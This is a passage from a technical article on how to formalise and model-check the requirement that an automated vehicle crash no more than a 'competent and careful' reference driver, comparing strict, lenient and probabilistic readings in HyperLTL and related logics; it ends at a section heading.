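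The names "strict" and "lenient" are right only if the reference driver has at least one run in every scenario. With that condition, the strict reading implies the lenient one. If the vehicle collides, the strict reading rules out any reference run that avoids the collision, so every reference run must collide. Without that condition, a manufacturer would do best under the strict reading with a reference driver that covers as few scenarios as possible. A regulation should therefore state separately what applies outside the scenarios its driver model covers.

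### The best response or the worst

Under the strict reading, only the reference driver's best response matters. Adding slower drivers to the model changes nothing, and adding a faster one can only raise the standard. Under the lenient reading, by contrast, the slowest driver sets the standard, as shown in the previous section.

There is a decent case for the strict reading. Regulation 157 uses the word "preventable", and in ordinary English a collision is preventable if someone could have prevented it. It also seems reasonable to expect a good response from a computer every time, since it doesn't get tired or look away. The vehicle in the example already responds faster than the fastest reference driver. It fails above 12 metres per second only because its brakes are weaker, and at those speeds the extra braking distance is greater than the distance it saves by responding sooner.

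But under the strict reading, the vehicle fails if it crashes in the 26 m cut-in, even though the reference driver avoids that crash only 4% of the time. No real driver responds in 0.7 seconds every time, so the vehicle is being compared with a driver who doesn't exist. The problem gets worse if the reference driver can also steer. The simulated driver of Schumann and colleagues sometimes avoids the collision by swerving without braking. With such a model, the best run might be a well-timed swerve in one scenario and hard braking in the next, and the vehicle would have to match both. De Gelder and Op den Camp raise a practical concern about any requirement that covers scenarios one by one. A vehicle that avoids every collision a skilled driver can reasonably avoid could take a long time to build and validate, and a less perfect vehicle released earlier might already have made the roads safer.

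The lenient reading has the opposite fault. A much worse vehicle, with the same brakes but a response time of 1.25 seconds, needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. The slowest reference driver needs exactly as much, so the vehicle meets the lenient reading at every gap. From 37 metres the vehicle crashes every time, while the reference driver crashes only with a response time above 1.467 seconds, which is again about 4% of the time. The manufacturer can still excuse the vehicle's crash because the reference driver sometimes crashes from that distance too.

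A single crash that a competent and careful driver might also have had is no evidence that the vehicle drives worse than such a driver. This argument is less convincing if the vehicle crashes in the same way whenever the scenario recurs. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that driving ability varies and that a less skilled driver's performance in a critical scenario could be an unsatisfying reference. It recommends models in which ability dominates, but warns that an overly careful driver could make the automated vehicle too conservative to be useful.

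Both readings also depend heavily on where the range of responses ends. In their case study, de Gelder and Op den Camp gave the driver a log-normal response time with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28. A log-normal distribution has no slowest value, and its fastest values come arbitrarily close to zero. Applied to the whole distribution, the strict reading would require the vehicle to match a driver who responds almost instantly, and the lenient reading would permit every crash, since some response is always slow enough to collide. The tails therefore have to be cut off somewhere, but they are where data on human drivers are thinnest. Cutting 1% from each end leaves a range of about 0.44 to 1.76 seconds, and cutting 0.1% leaves about 0.35 to 2.2. At 15 metres per second, cutting 0.1% instead of 1% adds nearly 7 m to the largest gap from which the lenient reading permits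 a crash.

The weak reading is a poor standard for approval. Suppose a vehicle's response time varies between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, its slowest run needs 38.25 m to stop, so it sometimes crashes from 38 m, a distance at which the reference driver never crashes. It still meets the weak reading there because its quickest run avoids the collision. The result also may not hold after engineers remove some of the vehicle's possible runs, since they may remove the one that avoided the crash.

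It is more useful as an early check on a design. Suppose the engineers have chosen the brakes but not the software, and model the response time as anything from 0 to 0.5 seconds. The quickest run needs w²/12, which is within the fastest reference driver's 0.7w + w²/15 up to 42 metres per second. Above that speed, even an instant response can't make up for the weaker brakes, so work on the software alone would be wasted. Passing the check proves less than failing it, because the run that succeeds may differ between scenarios, and a single design has to cope with all of them.

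### A driver with only one response

A regulator can avoid all of this by choosing a model driver with one response time, as Regulation 157 does. The strict and lenient readings then coincide. In the example, with a single response time t for the reference driver, the vehicle passes at every gap up to a closing speed of

w = 60(t − 0.5).

Each extra tenth of a second in the reference driver's response time raises the limit by 6 metres per second. At 1.1 seconds, the middle of the range, the limit is 36 metres per second. The regulator still has to decide how good a driver to require, but now does so openly by choosing a number.

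According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the response time of Waymo's NIEON driver increases linearly with the time the surprising event takes to unfold. Waymo chooses the height of the line, which it compares to choosing a percentile of the human population. It sets the line lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles, so the standard is stricter where a collision is more likely to injure someone severely. The evasive manoeuvre doesn't vary. Waymo compares the numbers of collisions and serious injuries within groups of similar scenarios, so a better result in one scenario can make up for a worse one in the same group, and the pass mark as a whole fits none of the four readings.

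A single response may be the wrong one. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two models of Regulation 157 on 38 real cut-ins from an American study of everyday driving. In each one, a human driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. They replaced the human's braking with the model's. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

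Performance model 1 braked in 34 of the events, later than the human in 27 of them and half a second later in the median case. It crashed in three of those 34 events and in none of the other four, where it never braked. Performance model 2 avoided every crash, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human did, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Two deterministic models of the same "competent and careful" driver thus behaved differently from each other and from the people they are meant to represent.

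In the three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. People tend to respond sooner when a conflict develops quickly, but performance model 1 takes the same time to respond however urgent the situation is. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews models in which evidence of danger builds up until the driver acts. It notes that these models capture the effect of urgency and that companies already use them as reference drivers. Such a model can still be deterministic if it returns one response time for each scenario. Some apparent human variation therefore comes from differences between scenarios, and a better deterministic model can include it. It can't include the variation that remains when the scenario is the same, or the choice between braking and steering. Olleja and colleagues used only events in which the human had braked, because the regulation's models cannot steer.

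Their data also show how hard it is to find out what human drivers "avoid", because each cut-in happened once, to one driver. That driver avoided the collision, so under the strict reading the vehicle must avoid it too. The lenient reading depends on whether another careful driver would have crashed there, which can't be determined from the record of a single drive. Presumably most would not have, since crashes made up less than 0.5% of the 685 cut-in events from which the researchers drew their sample.

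### Comparing probabilities

The probabilistic reading keeps the variation in response times and weights each time by its probability. This requires a distribution as well as a range. Two experts could agree on a range of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds and still disagree about how often each value occurs. At a gap of 31.5 m, the reference driver has a 50% chance of colliding if all response times in that range are equally likely, but a 25% chance if the likelihood is highest at 0.7 seconds and falls in a straight line to zero at 1.5 seconds.

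For a vehicle that always responds in the same way, the probabilistic reading is almost as demanding as the strict one. Its collision probability in each scenario is either 0 or 1, so it may crash only where the reference driver is certain to crash too, and a 96% chance isn't enough. The example vehicle therefore has the same limit as before, 12 metres per second.

The vehicle can pass at 15 metres per second by becoming less consistent. If its response time varies evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 seconds, with the same average as before, it collides 67% of the time from 26 m, against 96% for the reference driver. Both always collide at gaps up to 25.5 m. Beyond that, the vehicle's collision probability falls to zero by 27 m, while the reference driver's doesn't reach zero until 37.5 m, so the vehicle passes at every gap. But it now sometimes crashes from 26.5 m, which the consistent vehicle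 never did. If a regulator instead allowed a margin of 6.25 percentage points, the consistent vehicle would also pass at 15 metres per second.

Another option is to require the vehicle to avoid the collision wherever the reference driver's chance of colliding is below a threshold, which is 0.5 in de Gelder and Op den Camp's case study. In the example, a slower response always needs a longer gap, so a threshold of 0.5 is the same as comparing the vehicle with a single deterministic driver who has the median response time of 1.1 seconds. The vehicle then passes at speeds up to 36 metres per second.

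HyperLTL can't express any of these comparisons, because it asks only whether a suitable trace exists and not how likely it is. Several logics add probabilities. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, introduced one for Markov chains, which are diagrams of states in which every arrow has a probability. Its quantifiers range over starting states instead of traces, and its formulas compare the probabilities of what happens from there. If each starting state of the joined system has a label for its scenario, the probabilistic reading becomes

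∀σ ∀σ′. (veh_σ ∧ ref_σ′ ∧ start(σ, σ′)) → P(F c_σ) ≤ P(F c_σ′),

where start(σ, σ′) means that the two states have the same scenario label. No run of the vehicle has to match any particular run of the driver. In one of the paper's examples, a chain reaches its target from one state with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 and from another with 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2. The routes differ, but both sums are 0.44, so a formula that requires equal probabilities is true. One has to be careful with the other car, though. If its path is random in the model and not part of the starting state, the probabilities average over all its paths, and the vehicle can again offset a crash on one path by avoiding a crash on another.

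In a related logic, HyperPCTL*, a formula can refer to individual random runs by name and so give the probability of something that involves two runs together (*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, 2019). Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, use it to set a limit on the chance that two robots wandering over a grid end up in the same cell. The comparative requirement could similarly set a limit on the chance that the vehicle collides and an independently drawn run of the reference driver in the same scenario does not. In the 26 m cut-in, this chance is about 4%. Such a limit is a graded version of the strict reading, which is violated if any such pair of runs is possible, however unlikely.

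Probabilities don't remove the original ambiguity if some of the driver's choices have no probabilities assigned to them. Suppose a regulator knows that one kind of careful driver has response times spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.1 seconds and another from 1.1 to 1.5 seconds, but doesn't know how common each kind is. From 26 m, the first kind has about a 92% chance of colliding and the second always collides. The example vehicle, which always collides, does worse than the first kind and no worse than the second, so it is still unclear whether the vehicle passes.

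The usual model for such a mixture of choice and chance is a *Markov decision process*, in which a *scheduler* makes the choices and the remaining steps are random. The collision probability then depends on the scheduler, so the requirement must again specify "every" or "some", this time for schedulers. If it must hold for every scheduler of the vehicle and every scheduler of the driver, it compares the vehicle's highest collision probability with the driver's lowest, and the vehicle fails. If for every scheduler of the vehicle there only has to be some scheduler of the driver for which it holds, it compares the two highest probabilities, and the vehicle passes.

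Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, study comparisons of this kind, though without mixing "for all" and "there is". One of their examples gets a fair coin toss from biased bits by reading two bits, keeping the first if they differ, and starting again otherwise. The scheduler may give each bit a different bias, as long as 0 comes up between 59% and 61% of the time. The two outcomes are then no longer exactly equally likely, but their probabilities are within 0.05 of each other for every scheduler. A regulator who can't say how common each kind of driver is could likewise ask for a guarantee with a margin that holds for every mixture of drivers. Whether a program can check such a guarantee depends on the formula. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, note that model checking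 is undecidable for HyperPCTL in general once choice and chance mix, but they give efficient algorithms for many direct comparisons of probabilities.

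## When do two drives count as the same scenario?

The strict, lenient and weak readings all compare drives with the same scenario inputs. In the formulas, this condition is same(π, ρ), and it has to hold at every step. This was easy to check in the cut-ins so far, because the other car's path didn't depend on the car behind it.

In the Regulation 157 simulations, the car that cuts in holds its forward speed and moves sideways at a constant speed until it has changed lanes, so two drives have the same inputs if a few numbers agree. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran four driver models through 362 cut-ins that drones had filmed over German motorways. They used the other car's recorded path first and then simplified versions of it, and they varied the initial gap because the recorded gaps would have led to no collisions. The choice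 of simplification significantly affected the results. An authority that matches drives by a few parameters may therefore compare the vehicle with a driver who faced a slightly different manoeuvre.

In some simulations with the recorded path, the car cutting in hit the side of the simulated driver's car. A real driver cutting in would presumably have noticed the car alongside and stayed in lane, but the path was fixed.

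### When the other driver reacts

Take the braking example again, with a closing speed of 15 metres per second. The vehicle responds in 0.5 seconds and the reference driver in 0.7 to 1.5. Suppose the other driver looks in the mirror after 0.6 seconds, carries on if the car behind is braking, and otherwise steers back and is out of the lane a second later.

The vehicle is already braking at 0.6 seconds, so the other driver carries on. The reference driver is never braking at that point, so the other driver always steers back. From then on, the other car's path in every trace of the vehicle differs from its path in every trace of the reference driver, so same(π, ρ) is false for every pair.

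| Gap | Vehicle | Reference driver | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 m | Crashes, 25 cm short | Never crashes: even without braking, contact would come at 1.73 s, and the lane is clear at 1.6 s | Holds | Fails |
| 20 m | Crashes | Always crashes, at 1.49 s or earlier | Holds | Fails |

At 26 m the strict reading holds although the vehicle has a crash that the reference driver always avoids, and at 20 m the lenient reading fails although no reference driver could have done better. Neither result depends on how the reference driver performs, because none of its many runs match the vehicle's. In the strict reading, same(π, ρ) is one of the conditions to the left of the arrow, so if no pair of traces matches, the formula is true whatever happens on them, which logicians call *vacuous* truth. In the lenient reading, same(π, ρ) is part of what the matching trace must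 satisfy, so any crash without a match makes the formula false. The pedestrian on the motorway caused the same problem because the reference driver had no runs there.

A model checker that reports "the strict reading holds" gives no warning of this. The engineer can find out by also checking

∀ⱽπ ∃ᴿρ. same(π, ρ),

which is false as soon as one trace of the vehicle has no counterpart.

### Sharing the start, or sharing the policy

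The simplest repair is to compare the two traces only at the first step, as one version of observational determinism in Finkbeiner's survey does with public inputs. In the mirror example, both readings then correctly fail at 26 m and hold at 20 m.

It works there because the other driver follows one definite rule. Suppose instead that the model lets the other car either hold its speed or brake to a standstill at 6 m/s². The follower is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind the other car, which is travelling at 15 m/s. If the other car holds its speed, the vehicle needs a gap of 26.25 m and the slowest reference driver needs 37.5 m, so neither crashes. If it brakes at once, the vehicle needs about 71 m and even the fastest reference driver needs 62 m, so both crash. The vehicle does as well as the reference driver in both cases, yet it fails the strict reading, which now compares a reference driver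 behind a steady car with a vehicle behind a braking one. The lenient reading has the opposite problem. It would accept a vehicle that ran into the steady car from 40 m, because the reference driver would have hit the braking one.

A better repair is to require the other road users to decide in the same way in both drives. A *policy* is a rule that gives a road user's next action for every possible history of what they have seen. If the policy includes chance, the simulation generates its random draws from a number called the *random seed*, which fixes the outcome. The simulation can record the policy's name and the seed in the trace as propositions that never change. Then same(π, ρ) compares the starting state, the policy and the seed, and the paths may differ. In the 40 m example, "hold speed" and "brake" are two policies, so each drive of the vehicle is compared with drives of the reference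 driver behind a car that follows the same policy, and the vehicle passes.

This repair assumes a good model of how other people would have reacted to a driver who wasn't there. Using the same seed for both drives may also not keep their random numbers matched. If the simulation draws random numbers in the order it needs them, one extra decision in one drive shifts all its later draws. Giving each road user a separate series, with a fixed number for each time step, avoids this.

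An investigator can't recover the other driver's policy from a recording. Suppose the vehicle crashes from 26 m and the recording shows that the other car carried on. If its driver always carries on, the reference driver would have crashed 96% of the time, and the lenient reading accepts the vehicle's crash. But if its driver steers back unless the car behind brakes, the reference driver would never have crashed, and the vehicle's crash is a breach. The recording fits both policies because it shows only what the other driver did after the vehicle braked, not what they would have done if it hadn't. If a driver makes ten decisions, and before each one sees only whether the car behind is braking, there are 2,046 possible histories, and a recording shows the response to only ten of them. Policies are therefore known in a simulation, where someone has written them, but mostly unknown for crashes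 on the road.

### Other road users as players

Some logics treat the other road users as players in a game. At each step every player chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. A *strategy*, like a policy, maps each finite history to a move. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL*, combine such games with comparisons between runs. Their logic, HyperATL\*, has a quantifier ⟦A⟧ρ, which means "whatever strategy the players in A adopt, some resulting run ρ satisfies the following". The original paper, *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021), also lets each run come from a game of its own, so the vehicle and the reference driver can be separate models. One version of the comparative requirement is

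∀ⱽπ. ⟦driver⟧ᴿρ. F c_π → (start(π, ρ) ∧ F c_ρ),

where start(π, ρ) means that both runs begin in the same situation, which the other road users choose with their first move. The vehicle's crash is then a breach only if a driver with the reference driver's options could have guaranteed to avoid a collision from that start.

The guarantee matters because a strategy can't depend on what happens later. Suppose a pedestrian in the middle of the lane steps left or right just after the driver has had to commit to a swerve. The vehicle swerves left, the pedestrian steps left, and the vehicle hits them. Under the strict reading this is a breach, since a reference driver who swerved right would have missed this pedestrian. But no vehicle could pass this test in both cases without knowing the future. Under the game formula it is not a breach, because each swerve fails against one of the pedestrian's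 moves. Beutner and Finkbeiner give a similar example from computer security, in which a scheduler has to pass each secret number to one of two programs, one that leaks odd numbers and one that leaks even ones. A HyperLTL formula allows the matching run to be chosen after all the numbers are known, so that run can always use the harmless program, whereas a real scheduler would have to guess.

The game formula assumes that other road users make the worst moves the model allows. If the model allows the other car to brake to a standstill, no reference driver can guarantee to avoid it from 60 m at the speeds above, so a vehicle that runs into a *steadily moving* car from 60 m still meets the requirement. A regulator who uses this formula therefore has to list which moves other road users may make, which again raises the question of what is "reasonably foreseeable".

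HyperATL\* also chooses a fresh strategy for the second run, so it doesn't express "the same policy in both drives". An extension by Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, can make several players use one strategy, but only within a single run. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, give strategies names, and a formula can use a named strategy more than once:

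∀x ∀y ∃z. (F c_π → F c_ρ)[π : (x, y), ρ : (x, z)].

Here x is the policy of the other road users, y determines the vehicle's open choices and z determines the reference driver's. Because x appears in both runs, this is the lenient reading with a shared policy. The other road users must not be able to tell which of the two models they face, because otherwise a single policy could treat the two models differently. The logic can express such limits on what a player observes. On real roads, people may behave differently around a car if they recognise it as driverless.

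But model checking for this logic is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Beutner and Finkbeiner have an algorithm for formulas in which each strategy belongs to only one run, but it doesn't cover the formula above, which shares x between runs. Even for the formulas the algorithm covers, their tool handles only small models. In a series of planning problems with a two-minute limit, the largest it solved had 110 states. An older strategy logic that judges one run at a time can also express the formula above, because the formula compares only whether each run ends in a collision. For a finite list of policies, it is probably more practical to record each policy's name in the trace and use ordinary HyperLTL.

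### Where the scenario begins

All these repairs start the vehicle and the reference driver in the same state, so someone has to decide when the scenario starts. Suppose an automated vehicle travelling at 30 m/s passes a slow queue in the next lane. A car pulls out 18 m ahead at 20 m/s, and the vehicle hits it. If the scenario starts when the car begins to drift, the simulation gives Performance model 1 the same speed and gap. The model also crashes, so there is no breach. But a careful driver might have slowed to 24 m/s when the queue came into view. After ten seconds at that speed, this driver would have been 60 m further back, and the car would have pulled out 78 m ahead. If the scenario starts when the queue comes into view, and the reference driver slows in this way, the vehicle's crash is a breach.

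A late start can also penalise caution. A vehicle that slows for the queue will usually never enter the conflict in which the reference driver is tested. It meets the requirement because it doesn't crash, but a study that counts only the outcomes of conflicts leaves out the conflicts it prevented. Suppose the vehicle has slowed to 24 metres per second when a car pulls out 8 m ahead, and it hits the car. The closing speed is 4 metres per second, and Performance model 1 would have needed only about 7 m to avoid the collision, so the crash is a breach. If the vehicle had stayed at 30 metres per second and hit the car from the same distance, the crash would have been acceptable, because Performance model 1 would have needed 21 m.

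Small differences in starting conditions also matter. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of the driving software Autoware.Universe in three rounds of 36 cut-ins. The software had no collisions, and a score based on the shortest time to collision put 98 of the 108 runs in the most cautious of five classes. The only two runs in the most aggressive class both started with the vehicles already overlapping lengthwise, by 13 and 6 cm. Across all the runs, those that started with more time to collision tended to get more cautious scores, so the software's apparent caution depends partly on the situation in which the test placed it.

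Starting the scenario early helps only if the reference driver can anticipate. Performance model 1 can't, because it reacts only once the other car drifts. ReD may be able to, since Waymo (2026) built it partly on a model of how people adapt their driving. An early start also gives the traffic more time to react. Another car may move into the 60 m that the careful driver left open, or the cut-in may never happen, so the comparison depends heavily on the model of the other road users. The assumption of a fixed path is much easier to defend with a late start. A regulator could reasonably use a late start to test the emergency response and an early one to test anticipation.

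### Comparing events that happen at different times

HyperLTL steps through its traces in parallel, which is enough to check whether both drives end in a collision. But a regulator might also want the vehicle to hit no harder than the reference driver. From 20 m, if the other car carries on, the vehicle hits it at 8.7 metres per second after 1.56 seconds, while the fastest reference driver hits it at 9.1 metres per second after 1.49 seconds. Because the impacts happen at different times, a formula that compares the closing speeds step by step never compares the two impact speeds. This is easy to fix for a single number such as impact speed, because each model can store it and the formula can compare the stored values later.

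The problem is harder to avoid when timing affects same(π, ρ) itself. Suppose a pedestrian steps out when an approaching car is 40 m away. If the car starts 100 m away, the pedestrian steps out after 4 seconds in a drive at 15 m/s and after 4.6 seconds in a drive at 13 m/s. The pedestrian makes the same decision in both drives, but the traces disagree for 0.6 seconds, so they don't match.

Requirements that compare different steps of different traces are *asynchronous hyperproperties*. One logic for them, A-HLTL, adds quantifiers over *stutterings*. A stuttering of a trace repeats some of its states a finite number of times, like a recording that someone pauses now and then. The lenient reading becomes

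∀ⱽπ ∃ᴿρ ∃β▶π ∃β′▶ρ. F c_β → (same(β, β′) ∧ F c_β′),

where β▶π means that β is a stuttering of π. If same compares only whether the pedestrian is waiting or crossing, pausing the faster car's recording for 0.6 seconds makes the drives match. Proofs about continuous motion stretch time in a similar way. The danger is that pauses hide durations. A pedestrian who crosses in two seconds now matches one who takes ten, although the difference may decide whether a driver can stop. Durations that matter would have to be separate inputs.

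Model checking is undecidable for A-HLTL, even for finite-state models. For a more general logic, *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (2025) shows that the problem is as hard as deciding which statements of second-order arithmetic are true. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) therefore uses a game that can prove a requirement but can't always refute it. Applied to the formula above, the game has a *refuter*, who extends the vehicle's run one step at a time, and a *verifier*, who responds by extending the reference driver's run. The verifier also decides which of the two recordings to pause. For each run, the game keeps a short window of recent states and a pointer to the current position in that window. An automaton tracks whether the formula still holds.

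If the verifier has a winning strategy, the requirement holds, because someone who can find a match without seeing the rest of the vehicle's run could also find one after seeing all of it. If the verifier loses, the requirement may still hold, but for some classes of problem a loss proves a violation. One such class is models in which every run ends within a fixed number of steps, as a simulated cut-in normally does. For a loss to prove a violation there, the window must be as long as the longest run, so that the verifier sees the vehicle's whole run in advance. However, the size of the game grows exponentially with the window, and a three-second cut-in recorded every hundredth of a second has 300 steps.

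Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool, HyMCA, was faster than an earlier tool on 16 of 17 benchmarks with runs of limited length. On the largest, with 2,821 states, it finished in under two minutes, while the earlier tool had not finished after five. HyMCA could also check systems that run forever, which no earlier tool could do automatically for this logic. Checking a simple data buffer took half a second, and checking a version with a delay and a window of three states took 32 seconds. But in all these benchmarks the existential quantifiers range only over pauses. The comparative requirement also needs the verifier to find a run of the reference driver. They work through only one example of that kind, and it has three states.

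## How does a model checker handle a reference driver that has choices?

A reference driver with choices is hard to check even when both models have finitely many states and all runs advance in step, so that a program could in principle examine everything either model can do.

In the braking example, time passes in steps, the gap is a number of cells, and the follower closes at 3 cells per step. Each step of braking reduces the closing speed by 1 before the gap shrinks, so braking to a closing speed of zero uses 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells. The automated vehicle starts braking after two steps and needs 9 cells in total. The reference driver may start after one, two or three steps and needs 6, 9 or 12 cells. A collision happens when the gap falls below zero. The other car holds its speed, so scenarios differ only in their starting gap.

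### The strict reading: search for one bad pair

Under the strict reading, a breach is a pair of runs in the same scenario, one where the driver avoids the collision and one where the vehicle doesn't. A model checker can look for such a pair by running the two models side by side as one larger system. Security researchers call this technique *self-composition*, because they usually run copies of a single program.

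Each joint state consists of one state of the vehicle and one of the driver. The program starts both from the same gap and tries every joint step, keeping a list of the joint states it has visited. It stops when it finds a state in which the vehicle has crashed and the driver is safe, or when there are no new states left. From a gap of 8 cells, it finds this pair:

| Step | Vehicle: gap, closing speed | Driver: gap, closing speed |
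|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 3 | 8, 3 |
| 1 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | crash | 2, 0 |

If the other car could also make choices, each joint step would use the same choice for both halves, so the program would never compare drives with different inputs. If runs could go on forever, the program would have to look for a loop in which the driver stays safe indefinitely. Both cases are ordinary model checking of a trace property, on a system whose number of states is at most the product of the two halves' sizes.

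The tool MCHyper does this for hardware circuits. According to Finkbeiner, it builds a new circuit from several copies of the original and adds a monitor that recognises violations. *AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) reports that MCHyper can handle circuits with thousands of latches, which store one bit each.

### The lenient reading: compute where no driver crashes

The pair in the table does not prove a breach under the lenient reading, because from 8 cells a driver who waits two steps also crashes, which excuses the vehicle. The vehicle breaches the lenient reading when it crashes in a scenario where *no* run of the driver crashes, and a joint run contains only one run of the driver. The checker therefore has to find the scenarios in which no run of the driver crashes.

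A model checker can follow all the driver's possible runs at once. Starting from a gap of 8 cells, the driver has a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 3 after one step, written (5, 3). After two steps, the state is (3, 2) if the driver has braked and (2, 3) if not. After three steps, the possibilities are (2, 1), (0, 2) and a crash, so some driver can crash from 8 cells. If the set of possibilities never contained a crash, the vehicle would have to avoid the collision too.

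In this calculation the driver model is a *nondeterministic automaton*. It reads the scenario one step at a time, may have several possible next states, and accepts the scenario if at least one of its runs crashes. The check requires the *complement*, an automaton that accepts exactly the scenarios the original rejects. Swapping crashes and non-crashes does not generally produce the complement, because the swapped automaton accepts a scenario if at least one run avoids the crash. From 8 cells, both automata accept, because some runs crash and others do not. Swapping works only if the driver has one run per scenario, as in Regulation 157, because the set of possibilities then always has exactly one member.

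Following sets can take a lot of computation, since a model with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states. Few of these sets occur in the braking example, but many more occur with an artificial driver who watches a neighbouring car. At every step, the car either drifts (D) or holds steady (S). The driver may look away once, at any moment, and look back k steps later. If the car is then doing something different from what the driver last saw, they crash. Otherwise they are safe from then on.

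When k = 2, the model has seven states: watching, safe, crashed, and four for a driver who is looking away. Those four record whether the driver last saw the car drift (D) or hold steady (S), and whether they will look back at the next step or the one after. If the car drifts and then holds steady, the driver may still be watching, may have looked away after the first step remembering D, or may have just looked away remembering S. If the car then holds steady again, the driver who remembers D looks back and crashes. A crash is impossible only if the car always repeats its movement from two steps earlier, so the only scenarios in which no driver crashes are DDDD…, SSSS…, DSDS… and SDSD….

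For general k, the set of possible driver states records the car's last k movements, and there are 2ᵏ combinations of these.

| Steps until the driver looks back (k) | States of the driver model | Sets the checker must distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 23 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 43 | 2,097,151 |

With steps of a tenth of a second, the last row describes a driver who looks away for two seconds.

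A cleverer construction can't avoid the growth. Suppose an automaton for the complement with k = 2 could be in the same state after DS, on its way to accepting DSDS…, as after DD, on its way to accepting DDDD…. It would then also accept DD followed by DSDS…, because from that state on it can't tell the two beginnings apart. But a driver can crash in that scenario by looking away at the second step. So each of the 2ᵏ beginnings needs a state of its own. This argument counts states and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about how fast computers can solve problems. (For runs that never end, following sets is not enough in general, and complementation is more expensive still.)

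In practice a checker can often avoid building the whole complement. Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool AutoHyper builds the automaton for P_R described earlier, then uses a separate program to check that the automaton accepts every trace of the vehicle. Such programs explore only as much of the complement as they need and can stop at the first counterexample. For example, when the reference driver is the one who looks away, a vehicle that always crashes fails as soon as the program tries a car that drifts at every step. If the vehicle passes, there is no counterexample to let the program stop early.

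### How hard the two checks are

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the time or memory their hardest cases require. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Checking the strict reading is NL-complete in the size of the models. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic program can solve with memory that grows as the logarithm of the input's size. Checking the lenient reading is complete for PSPACE, where memory may grow as a polynomial of the input's size. Finkbeiner lists both results. NL is provably smaller than PSPACE, so the lenient reading is harder to check. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems require more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

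Checking the strict reading is PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula, as it is for LTL. Checking the lenient reading is EXPSPACE-complete, according to Beutner and Finkbeiner, so the hardest cases provably need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Each further alternation between ∀ and ∃ adds another exponential to the memory needed in the worst case.

The comparative requirement is a short formula about large models, so the size of the models usually matters more than the length of the formula. Checking it can still be hard. Deciding whether one nondeterministic finite automaton accepts every word that another accepts is PSPACE-complete. If each word is a scenario and acceptance means a crash, this is the lenient reading of the requirement, which asks whether the driver can crash in every scenario where the vehicle can.

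A cut-in that always ends within a fixed number of steps is somewhat easier to check. If the model includes the time, no run ever returns to an earlier state, and checking the lenient reading for such models is in coNP, according to Finkbeiner's survey. A breach, once found, is therefore quick to confirm. Given one crash of the vehicle, an official can follow the set of possible driver states step by step, and this set never contains more states than the driver model has. Finding a crash that proves a breach is hard because the number of possible recordings grows exponentially with their length.

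An approval authority can construct the automaton for P_R once for all vehicles, so it could also construct the complement once. Checking a vehicle would then mean searching a joint system for one bad run, as under the strict reading, although the joint system could be very large.

### Checking a vehicle is not the same as checking a rulebook

Model checking HyperLTL on finite models is decidable for every formula, so a program with enough time and memory can always check the lenient reading correctly. ∀∃ formulas are sometimes called undecidable, but that refers to *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any set of traces satisfies a formula. Model checking is the problem of deciding whether the traces of one given system do.

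Satisfiability is harder because the program has no system to start from, and a ∀∃ formula can require infinitely many traces. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each trace describes an agent that passes on data. Every agent must send at a moment when some agent receives. If each agent also receives exactly once and sends exactly once, one step later, then the agent that receives from the first must receive one step after the first did, the next must receive one step after that, and so on, so no finite set of agents is enough.

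Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, used this power to encode Post's correspondence problem. Each tile in the problem has one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and the question is whether some row of tiles has the same text along the top as along the bottom. No program can answer this for every set of tiles, so none can decide satisfiability for ∀∃ formulas either. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025), in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder*, proved that no program can eventually confirm every satisfiable formula, even if it is allowed to run forever on the others.

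A regulator might still run into this problem when drafting. The comparative requirement alone is satisfiable, because a vehicle that never collides meets it, but a regulator may want to know whether a set of requirements is consistent, or whether a new draft implies the old one. Finkbeiner and Hahn show that a program can decide whether one draft implies the other if both use only universal quantifiers over traces. There is no general method for drafts that mix ∀ and ∃.

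### A cheaper method: let two players build the runs

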